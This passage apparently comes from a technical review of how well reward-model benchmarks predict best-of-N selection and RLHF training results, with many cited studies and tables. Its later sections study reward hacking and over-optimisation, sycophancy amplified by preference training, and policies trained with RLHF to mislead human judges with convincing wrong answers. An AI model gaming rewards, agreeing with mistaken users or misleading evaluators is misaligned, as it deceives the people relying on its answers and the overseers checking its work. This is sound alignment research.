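This is a good reason to use a weaker generator. But the team also noticed that results on the seven tasks no longer correlated with one another when the generators were stronger. Choosing a generator whose results agree across tasks makes a high correlation with any general measure of quality more likely, so a developer using a stronger policy on the same tasks would probably see a correlation below 0.87.

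Current language models are far stronger than all four of these generators. Best-of-N selection can still help them on problems they only sometimes solve, but those problems are harder and the errors are probably less obvious. A reward model that detects the mistakes of Tulu 3 8B SFT may miss those of a much better model, and a different category could be the best predictor.

### When people or other judges decide the outcome

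Four other reward-model benchmarks include their own best-of-N tests. Each measures success differently, and the choice of measure affects which scores look useful.

The RMB benchmark (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 37 kinds of request where the aim is a helpful answer and 12 where it is a harmless one. GPT-4 graded the answers. The benchmark includes pairs of answers and lists in which a reward model must rank one answer above all the others. To test it, the team had reward models choose among five answers and measured the results on MixEval-Hard (questions with known answers), Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) and AdvBench (harmful requests).

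The lists generally predicted these results better than the pairs did, and RewardBench predicted them poorly. A list resembles best-of-N selection because both depend on which answer the reward model scores highest. Scores on the lists were also more spread out, which tends to raise correlations. The evidence is thin because this test used reward models that output a number, and RMB's leaderboard includes only eight of them.

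RMB also shows why the intended outcome matters. Among its top ten models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, so a single average would be a poor guide to either one within this group. Picking models with high overall scores exaggerates the conflict, because a model weak on one aim must be strong on the other to qualify. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, the list scores for the two aims correlate at about +0.78.

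Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, used human judgement as an outcome. Their Chinese-language benchmark, CheemsBench, has five answers per prompt, which people ranked by comparing three at a time. To test best-of-N selection, the team had Qwen2-72B-Instruct write 32 answers to each of 87 new prompts. People marked each answer as better or not better than a fixed answer from the same model. Each of 26 reward models then selected answers, and its win rate depended on how people had marked them. The team also measured results on MT-Bench, in Chinese and English, with GPT-4o as the judge.

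Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the benchmark items that people had labelled. The human labels predicted the results better, possibly because they were more consistent. On the prompts from real users, 32% of GPT-4o's comparisons conflicted with one another, against 22% for people. Shared preferences between the benchmark's labellers and the final judge can't explain the difference, because the human labels predicted better even on the tasks that GPT-4o judged. CheemsBench also predicted the results better than RewardBench and RMB did, even on the English tasks. The win rates are imprecise, since with 87 prompts a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

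### Two specialised tests from 2026

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. The chosen answer covers points that matter to that user, and the rejected answer is generally good but omits those points. For the selection test, a small language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a larger one graded the selected answer against the user's own criteria.

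Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark reliably predicts how a reward model will perform in use, but the test covered only six reward models:

| Reward model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank in best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5 | 6 |
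| InternLM2-1.8B | 6 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two such lists. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

The squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/210 = 0.26. The model with the lowest benchmark score ranked second at best-of-N selection. With six models, ρ would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

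The team also reports a score of 0.918 on normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives most weight to the top of a ranking. Scores on this measure can be high even by chance. A random order of six models would average about 0.70, and an order with the right model first and the rest at random would average about 0.94. The 0.918 therefore mostly reflects one correct placement, which a random guess would get right one time in six.

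Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) study counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy in *PRMB*. In their benchmark, the chosen answer is the counsellor's original reply, and the rejected ones contain subtle mistakes, such as not listening to the client. Four language models each wrote 16 replies per prompt. The researchers judged each selected reply by its BERTScore, an automatic measure of its similarity to a counsellor's reference reply.

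The rank correlation with this outcome was 0.70 for PRMB and 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The published p-values correspond to only nine reward models, so swapping two models that are two places apart in a ranking could produce the whole difference. PRMB also has an advantage because both it and the outcome treat a counsellor's actual reply as the standard. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore does not fully capture whether a reply is appropriate as therapy. A reward model that prefers a better reply in different words could lose points on both measures.

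### The best predictor depends on the outcome

The five studies do not identify one score that predicts best-of-N selection in general:

| Study | Reward models | Answers per prompt | Measure of success | Best predictor reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | 16 | Seven tasks, mostly with checkable answers | Factuality, among its six categories |
| RMB | probably 8 | 5 | Known answers, difficult requests and safety | RMB's lists, in most comparisons |
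| CheemsBench | 26 | 32 | Human win rate and GPT-4o's grades | Comparisons labelled by people |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | 16 | The user's own criteria | Personalized RewardBench, but within chance |
| PRMB | 9 | 16 | Similarity to a counsellor's reply | PRMB, by a small margin |

In each of the last four studies, the researchers found that their own benchmark predicted better than the others they compared it with. They also chose the outcomes to predict, which usually resembled what their benchmark measures. The comparisons are still useful to a developer whose goal is close to the outcome tested, but they are a poor basis for ranking the benchmarks in general.

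For selection on exam-style questions, mathematics or code, Factuality and Math deserve more weight than the RewardBench 2 average gives them. For open-ended chat, the evidence favours human-judged comparisons, though the only direct test with human judgement as the outcome used 87 Chinese prompts.

A developer choosing between two shortlisted reward models can also test them directly. With 200 prompts from the intended use and 16 answers to each, both models score all 3,200 answers. People grade only the answer each model scores highest for each prompt, which is at most 400 answers and fewer if the models sometimes select the same one.

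## How well the scores predict the results of training

A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct performed best in the best-of-16 test by Malik and colleagues. When the team used it to train a policy with PPO, the policy's average score on nine tasks rose only from 54.1 to 54.5. Reward models with much lower benchmark scores raised the same policy's average to about 60.

In best-of-N selection, the reward model scores a fixed set of candidate answers, but during training the policy changes, and the reward model has to score kinds of answer that its own rewards have made common. Testing how well it does this takes at least one training run per reward model, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the result may depend on the algorithm, the amount of compute and other settings. If people then judge the finished policy,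 a mistake that people tend to make can go unnoticed, because the reward model also learned from human approval.

### Policies judged by Chatbot Arena's visitors

Frick and colleagues chose nine general-purpose reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena and the rest from MMLU-Pro and the MATH training set. For each prompt, each reward model's top-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The team used DPO to train one policy per reward model on these pairs. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

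| Reward model | PPE correctness, mean | PPE correctness, MATH | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1189 |
| *No further training* | | | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1176 |
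| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1172 |

Arena scores are calculated with the Bradley-Terry model. The best policy scored 38 points above the untrained one, which means it would win about 55% of decided votes between the two. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly ten points either way, so five of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. Four of the policies trained with them scored slightly below the untrained policy, and the fifth, trained with ArmoRM, scored 11 points above it, which is within the margin of error.

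Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these Arena scores better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried, with a reported correlation of 0.77. Correctness predicted them less well. Correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.60 for mean correctness accuracy and 0.75 for the MATH part, but only about 0.15 for GPQA and IFEval. With nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95 for votes and from about −0.1 to 0.9 for mean correctness. These intervals are too wide to show whether votes are the better guide.

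Vote accuracy also had an advantage as a predictor, because most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena and its visitors judged the outcome. Style accounts for part of the link between vote accuracy and the Arena scores. When the team adjusted those scores for the style of the answers, their correlations with vote accuracy fell slightly, while their correlations with correctness did not change.

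RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The team had picked all nine reward models from near the top of the RewardBench ranking, and differences in score there didn't help in choosing among them. For example, the policy trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the leaders on RewardBench, scored slightly below the untrained model. The result doesn't imply that RewardBench would mislead a developer comparing good reward models with bad ones.

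The same reward model had ranked the 20 assistants in PPE almost exactly as voters did, with a correlation of 0.95, but that ability didn't carry over to training either. Across the nine reward models, correlation with the voters' ranking was almost unrelated to the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy on single pairs predicts those scores better because it is a finer measure. DPO also learns from pairs of answers, so a reward model that is right only on average can still supply many wrong pairs.

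Frick and colleagues caution that their results apply only to one base model and to DPO. PPO generates new answers throughout training and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors in the rewards than DPO does.

### Four reward models and twelve data points

Liu and colleagues compared the RM-Bench scores of four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 family with the test results of the four policies trained with them using PPO. Each reward model had been trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. They gave each policy two tests in each of three areas: mathematics and reasoning, code, and safety. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the results (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores (p = 0.51).

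Both p-values match a calculation with 12 data points, from four policies and three task groups. The three results for each policy are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply. Even with 12 independent points, the 95% intervals would run from about −0.04 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, arguing that code answers vary little in style. The choice is reasonable, but choosing the measure for each task gives a team more ways to arrive at a high correlation.

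The team also measured how much each policy's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test with open-ended requests, dropped when the evaluation controlled for length and Markdown. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy in RM-Bench's chat category produced policies whose scores depended less on style. This is consistent with policies picking up the style bias of their reward models, but the comparison covers only four policies.

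### Seventeen PPO runs from one starting policy

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, on prompts from the Tulu preference mix. They report each run's best intermediate checkpoint. For comparison, training the same starting policy with DPO on the Tulu mix gives 60.3. The main results are as follows:

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
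|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both mixes | 72.9% | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both mixes, repeated | 71.9% | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu mix | 69.4% | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both mixes | 67.9% | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork mix, two epochs | 66.7% | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork mix, one epoch | 65.6% | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu mix, one epoch | 60.0% | 53.6 | 59.5 |
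| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu mix, three epochs | 49.8% | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Reversed preferences | 42.0% | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Reversed preferences | 21.9% | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Reversed preferences | 6.1% | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(A second table in the paper gives slightly different benchmark scores, such as 68.5% instead of 68.7% for the highest-scoring reward model from the Tulu family.)

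Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and were trained on data that included the Tulu mix. Their RewardBench 2 scores range from 49.8% to 68.7%, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. That 1.2-point range is hardly wider than chance would produce, since two of the reward models have identical settings and their policies differ by 0.8 points.

The category scores made no visible difference to training results within this group either. The reward model trained for three epochs at a high learning rate scored 57.3% on Factuality, 13 points below the one-epoch Tulu-mix model in the table, and its Focus score was only 2.4 points higher. It was also much worse at best-of-16 selection, but the policy trained with it ended 0.7 points ahead.

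The five other serious reward models all gave worse policies, scoring between 54.5 and 58.5. Two had trained only on the Skywork mix, so the prompts in their training data differed from the PPO prompts. Their high Focus scores did not make up for this, although the nine tasks did little to test skill at open-ended chat. The three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differed from the policy in lineage (the sequence of models each developed from). The difference is small, because Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The gap remained when the team repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy (β = 0.0325 instead of 0.05).

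One comparison changes only the reward model's base. All three reward models were trained on both mixes for one epoch at the same learning rate. The Tulu-based one scored 67.9% on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it scored 60.4. The two Llama-based ones scored 71.9% and 72.9%, and the policies trained with them scored 55.8 and 54.5.

The Llama-based reward models did best in the best-of-16 test, where the starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, also wrote the candidates, so they can't have been bad at judging its answers. The problem must lie in the size of the rewards or in the answers that appeared later in training. Malik and colleagues identify the mismatch but do not trace its cause.

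Across all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of +0.72 with the policies' results. Without the three controls trained on reversed preferences, the correlation is −0.72. The first figure is positive because the policy trained with the worst control collapsed, and the second is negative because the mismatched reward models had high scores but produced poor policies. The other benchmarks' correlations are also negative among the 14 remaining models, ranging from −0.29 for PPE's human votes to −0.81 for RewardBench.

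### Two judges with nearly equal accuracy

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that write out their reasoning before picking the better of two answers. Two of these judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, agree with benchmark labels about equally often. They scored 74.7% and 74.1% respectively on HelpSteer3 (a set of human preferences), 88.5% and 87.9% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE's votes.

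The team then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science and mathematics, code, and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues looked for the difference in the judges' written reasons. A judge might correctly prefer an empathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but give the reply's bullet points as the reason. They call this spurious correctness, and measure it as

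spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a wrong reason / all correct verdicts

On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts lacked a sound reason, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The fidelity score is a stricter measure than accuracy because it multiplies a judge's accuracy by the share of its correct verdicts that have a sound reason. It is 0.747 × 0.410 = 30.6% for RRM-32B and 0.741 × 0.600 = 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B is therefore 0.6 points higher in accuracy but about 14 points lower in fidelity.

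Across the policies trained with seven different judges, fidelity scores had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with average performance, and ordinary accuracy only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of that contrast comes from the single collapse. Without RRM-32B, the published results for the other six give these correlations:

| Test | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
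|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts the results of training better, but six judges from one model family are too few to show a reliable difference. Its main advantage is that it flagged the judge that failed. Fidelity also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons for most items and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them, so a judge with a valid but different reason could lose points.

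Training a judge only to give correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. Training Qwen3-14B this way raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training the same model with a reward that required both a correct verdict and a matching reason lowered spurious correctness to 29.2%. The policy trained with this second judge averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the one trained with the verdict-only judge.

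Average scores can hide a difference between a policy's chat performance and its correctness, as they do for reward models. After training with the smaller verdict-only judge, the policy's score on Arena-Hard-v2, which contains open-ended requests, rose from 26.5 to 53.1, but its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 67.6 to 58.3.

### A controlled test with mislabelled data

The experiments so far compare reward models that differ in many ways at once. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, varied one thing. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the true standard of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gives 90 comparisons. For each comparison they measured

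share of the gain kept = (score with the copy − starting score) / (score with the true standard − starting score)

where the true standard gives all three scores. Suppose that training with the true standard raises a policy from 1.0 to 3.0, and training with the copy raises it to 2.5. The copy then keeps 75% of the gain.

RewardBench accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for PPO. The correlations would probably be lower in real use, because all ten reward models had the same base and differed only in random label errors. Even among these models, some with similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

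Wen and colleagues also repeated the comparison by category. In the table, 1 would mean that accuracy ranks the resulting policies perfectly:

| Category | Best-of-N, accuracy in the same category | PPO, accuracy in the same category | PPO, accuracy on Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Math | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
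| Safety | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In best-of-N selection, accuracy on code or mathematics was the best predictor of results in the same subject. After PPO this pattern largely disappeared, and Safety accuracy predicted chat results better than Chat accuracy did. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO because every update changes the same weights. A weak mathematics score is therefore a reason to expect weak mathematics results from best-of-N selection, but it is much less useful for predicting how PPO will affect the policy's mathematics.

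The most predictive test items also paired a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N selection, but a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. PPO probably differs because training moves the policy towards better answers, which the reward model then has to tell apart. Many benchmark items instead pair a correct answer with a clearly wrong one. Wen and colleagues found that adding more answers per prompt made accuracy more predictive, even when the total number of answers stayed the same.

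### Rewards that are too close together

Training can be slow even when a reward model ranks answers accurately. Reinforcement learning slows when the rewards for the policy's own answers have low variance, meaning that they are almost equal. Razin and colleagues trace the slowdown to the gradient that PPO follows, which is then close to zero.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

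(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

In the earlier example with two invented reward models, the variances were about 0.0001 and 0.81. Their ratio is 8,100, and its cube root is about 20, so the guaranteed minimum training time is about 20 times as long for the model whose rewards are close together.

They also proved a more extreme result for a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each answer. Whatever the starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that is almost always wrong. The proof shows only that such cases exist, so ordinary training runs may not behave this way. But in experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, training with an imperfect reward model sometimes produced a better policy than training with the true reward, because the imperfect model's rewards were further apart.

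Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies their variance by 100 without making the reward model better at separating answers, so developers have to put rewards on a common scale before comparing variances. They also have to measure the variance on their own policy's answers, because it differs between policies. Low variance on the Tulu policy's answers could explain why training with the Llama-based reward models improved that policy so little. Malik and colleagues don't report the variances needed to test this.

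Benchmarks that record only the order of rewards miss such problems. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that one reason benchmark scores correlate weakly with training results may be that calibration, or how well the size of a reward matches the quality of an answer, is overlooked. It also cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict training results better than its average does. Frick and colleagues found this pattern across PPE's types of request.

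### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that wrong rankings can affect training in opposite ways. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes the score that determines an answer's probability at the rate

rate of change = probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

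Two kinds of scoring error have little effect on training. If a poor answer wrongly outscores a good one but its reward is still below the policy's average, training still generally makes the policy less likely to write it. If the policy almost never writes an answer, a wrong reward for it hardly matters over a limited amount of training.

An error can also help. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and that the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is

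0.01 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.69 × (−1) = −0.44

The rate is then 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. Training pushes the mediocre answer up about 26 times as fast, and the policy can produce almost nothing else for a long time.

If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98, and the rates become 0.020 for the excellent answer and −0.006 for the mediocre one. The policy now moves straight towards the excellent answer. A benchmark would penalise this reward model for failing to rank the mediocre answer above the bad ones, even though the error speeds up training. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

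The same mechanism makes partial credit risky. In one experiment, a policy had to satisfy two constraints in every answer. When one constraint was much easier for the policy than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both constraints could teach the policy to satisfy both.

Shang and colleagues tested whether these ideas improve prediction by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measuring the gains with another reward model, ArmoRM. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that doesn't count an error when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. The adjusted version usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. RewardBench 2 items also predicted the gains much less well than items from the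 training data.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Wen and colleagues start with the mildest form, where the reward is true quality plus random noise. Choosing answers with high rewards then also favours answers whose rewards were raised by noise, so part of the apparent gain is not real.

If quality and noise are both normally distributed, accuracy determines how large that part is. With ρ for the correlation between reward and quality,

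accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

real share of a reward gain = ρ²

An accuracy of 75% gives ρ = 0.71, so half of any increase in reward is real. At 90%, ρ = 0.95 and about 90% of the increase is real. If this model were correct, accuracy would be nearly all a developer needed to know, and more optimisation would never make answers worse. But Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to considerably different amounts of over-optimisation.

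Reward models' errors are concentrated in particular kinds of answer rather than spread evenly like random noise, and optimisation can lead to those answers. Frick and colleagues saw this even in best-of-N selection on programming tasks, where many reward models began to choose worse programs as the number of candidates grew.

A rare error can be enough to ruin a policy if training continues for long. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that raises its reward by a full point. In the 1,900 answers of RewardBench 2 Factuality, a flaw this rare would appear about twice, and it could change the score by at most about half a percentage point. If the policy learned to write only such answers, the KL penalty with β = 0.05 would be

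0.05 × ln(1,000) = 0.35

The policy gains a point of reward and pays about a third of a point, so the penalty does not prevent the change.

This seems to conflict with Shang and colleagues' finding that errors on rare answers do no harm, but their result applies to a limited amount of training. The longer training lasts, the rarer an answer has to be for the guarantee to hold, so stopping early gives some protection. Malik and colleagues used each run's best checkpoint, which may also have hidden differences between reward models, because a policy that peaked at 60 and then declined would look the same as one that stayed at 60.

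### Copying the recipe instead of the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to be accurate to train a policy well, but that accuracy alone is not enough. Their controls support the first claim. The reward model that scored 6.1% ruined its policy, and the one that scored 21.9%, slightly below chance, left its policy almost unchanged. But the accuracy required seems low. A control that scored 42.0% raised its policy to 56.4, as high as any of the three Llama-based reward models did with scores of around 70%.

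They advise developers to reuse the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than the finished model. This means training a new reward model on the same preference data with similar settings, starting from the model that will become the policy or a close relative. In the matched comparison above, switching from the Llama-based reward models to the Tulu-based one lowered the RewardBench 2 score by four to five points but raised the policy's score by five to six.

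This advice is based on evidence from one starting policy and one algorithm, and Frick and colleagues' DPO results don't show the same dependence on model family. In those results, InternLM2-7B-Reward produced the third-best policy even though it comes from a different family than the Llama policy it helped train. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which is from the Llama family, produced no improvement. A developer who plans to use DPO therefore has less reason than one who plans to use PPO to rule out a reward model from another family.

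## What models learn when rewarded for approval or for accuracy

A judge can prefer the answers of the model whose claims are less often true. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. GPT-4o preferred QwQ-32B's answers to those of Qwen 2.5 32B in 68.0% of comparisons, yet web searches supported 38.3% of the claims in an average QwQ answer, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5. DeepSeek-R1 won 55.0% of its comparisons with DeepSeek-V3, although searches supported 44.7% of its claims, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

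Models' writing therefore shows a split similar to the one between chat and factual scores. These comparisons don't show that training for approval causes it, since Chen and colleagues believe the reinforcement learning behind such models mainly targeted mathematics and code. Experiments that change the training itself are better evidence of the cause.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

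Sycophancy, in the sense used here, means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it more common. They start from the best policy under the penalised objective, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), and divide the answers to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct. If the starting model agrees with probability p, the trained policy agrees with probability

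p × m_agree / [p × m_agree + (1 − p) × m_correct]

Here m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m_correct is the same average over its correcting answers. Training makes agreement more common exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct.

Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer gets 0.1 more reward than every correcting one. At β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, so the trained policy agrees 76% of the time. A starting model that agreed only 1% of the time would end at 7%. If agreeing answers always scored even slightly higher, choosing the best of 16 answers from the 30% model would return an agreeing one 99.7% of the time.

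Stronger training can make agreement fall instead of rise. Suppose that agreeing answers still get 0.1, while one correcting answer in 100 is excellent and gets 0.5, and the other correcting answers get 0. At β = 1, agreement rises slightly, from 30% to 32%. At β = 0.05, the rare excellent corrections dominate the average and agreement falls to about 1%. Average rewards are therefore a reliable guide to the direction of change only when the policy stays close to its starting point.

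Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model describes labellers correctly, the average gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer. The reward model can therefore learn to favour correction on average even when labellers choose agreement in most comparisons. For example, if labellers pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, they pick it in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09.

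They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Chatbot Arena works this way. They did not test the conjecture, but if it is right, PPE's human votes are more exposed to this bias than labels from separate annotators would be.

### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure the gap in practice, Shapira and colleagues took questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a reply challenging the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

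For all three reward models, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. An existing model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

By the same measurement, the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The 30 to 40% figure doesn't show whether agreement rises overall, because that depends on the size of the gaps and on how often the starting model agrees. Style may also explain part of the gap, since the instruction to support the user probably produced a more encouraging tone and the team did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts don't concern facts. For example, one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and a model that agrees isn't misleading anyone.

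Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing with a user who is wrong. In the first example above, a penalty of 0.1 would bring agreement back to 30%. They prove that such a penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy, but they have not trained a model with it. To use it, a developer would need to detect both agreement and the user's mistake, and detecting the mistake takes the same knowledge that a factuality category tests.

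### Sycophancy that nobody preferred

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when no labeller has favoured agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers with 11 messages, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The open model OLMo-3-7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training with DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

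Only 11 training examples, or 0.004% of the data, had a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving up a right answer. About half of the pairs came from a rule that took the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. But Qwen3-32B gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

The DPO formula suggests why this matters. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each answer. Training on that reward moves a policy towards whatever the first model does more often than the second, including behaviour that the training prompts never elicit. Across 15 policies trained on answers from different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the policies'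 own rates. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the Qwen pairs lowered sycophancy to 0.6%.

In Tulu 3 8B, by contrast, the official DPO stage slightly lowered the sycophancy rate, although it also used preference data (the Tulu mix, with answers from many models). When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write new answers, DPO more than doubled the rate. Preference training therefore does not always increase sycophancy, and whether it does can depend on which models write the answers.

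Some sycophancy also appears before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models, from the raw pretrained model to the released assistant. They measured the gap in log-probability between a model's own answer and a wrong one, and how much that gap shrank when the prompt included a claim supporting the wrong answer. The model can switch to the wrong answer only if the claim closes the gap completely. A trained assistant usually starts with a larger gap, so it may switch less often even if the claim narrows the gap by the same amount.

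Every pretrained model already gave weight to such claims, and more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable source's. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version dropped correct answers more often than its pretrained model did at the same level of certainty. Some later versions had learned only from example answers, so preference training can't be the sole cause of giving way either.

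### When the judge cannot check the answer

A policy can also gain approval by making its wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known experiment on this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (they are not the team that trained reward models on reversed labels). They used PPO to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The question-answering model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The team trained it once with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model got a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

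People then judged the answers before and after training, with three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. They approved more answers after training, but correctness barely changed. The clearest measure is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right:

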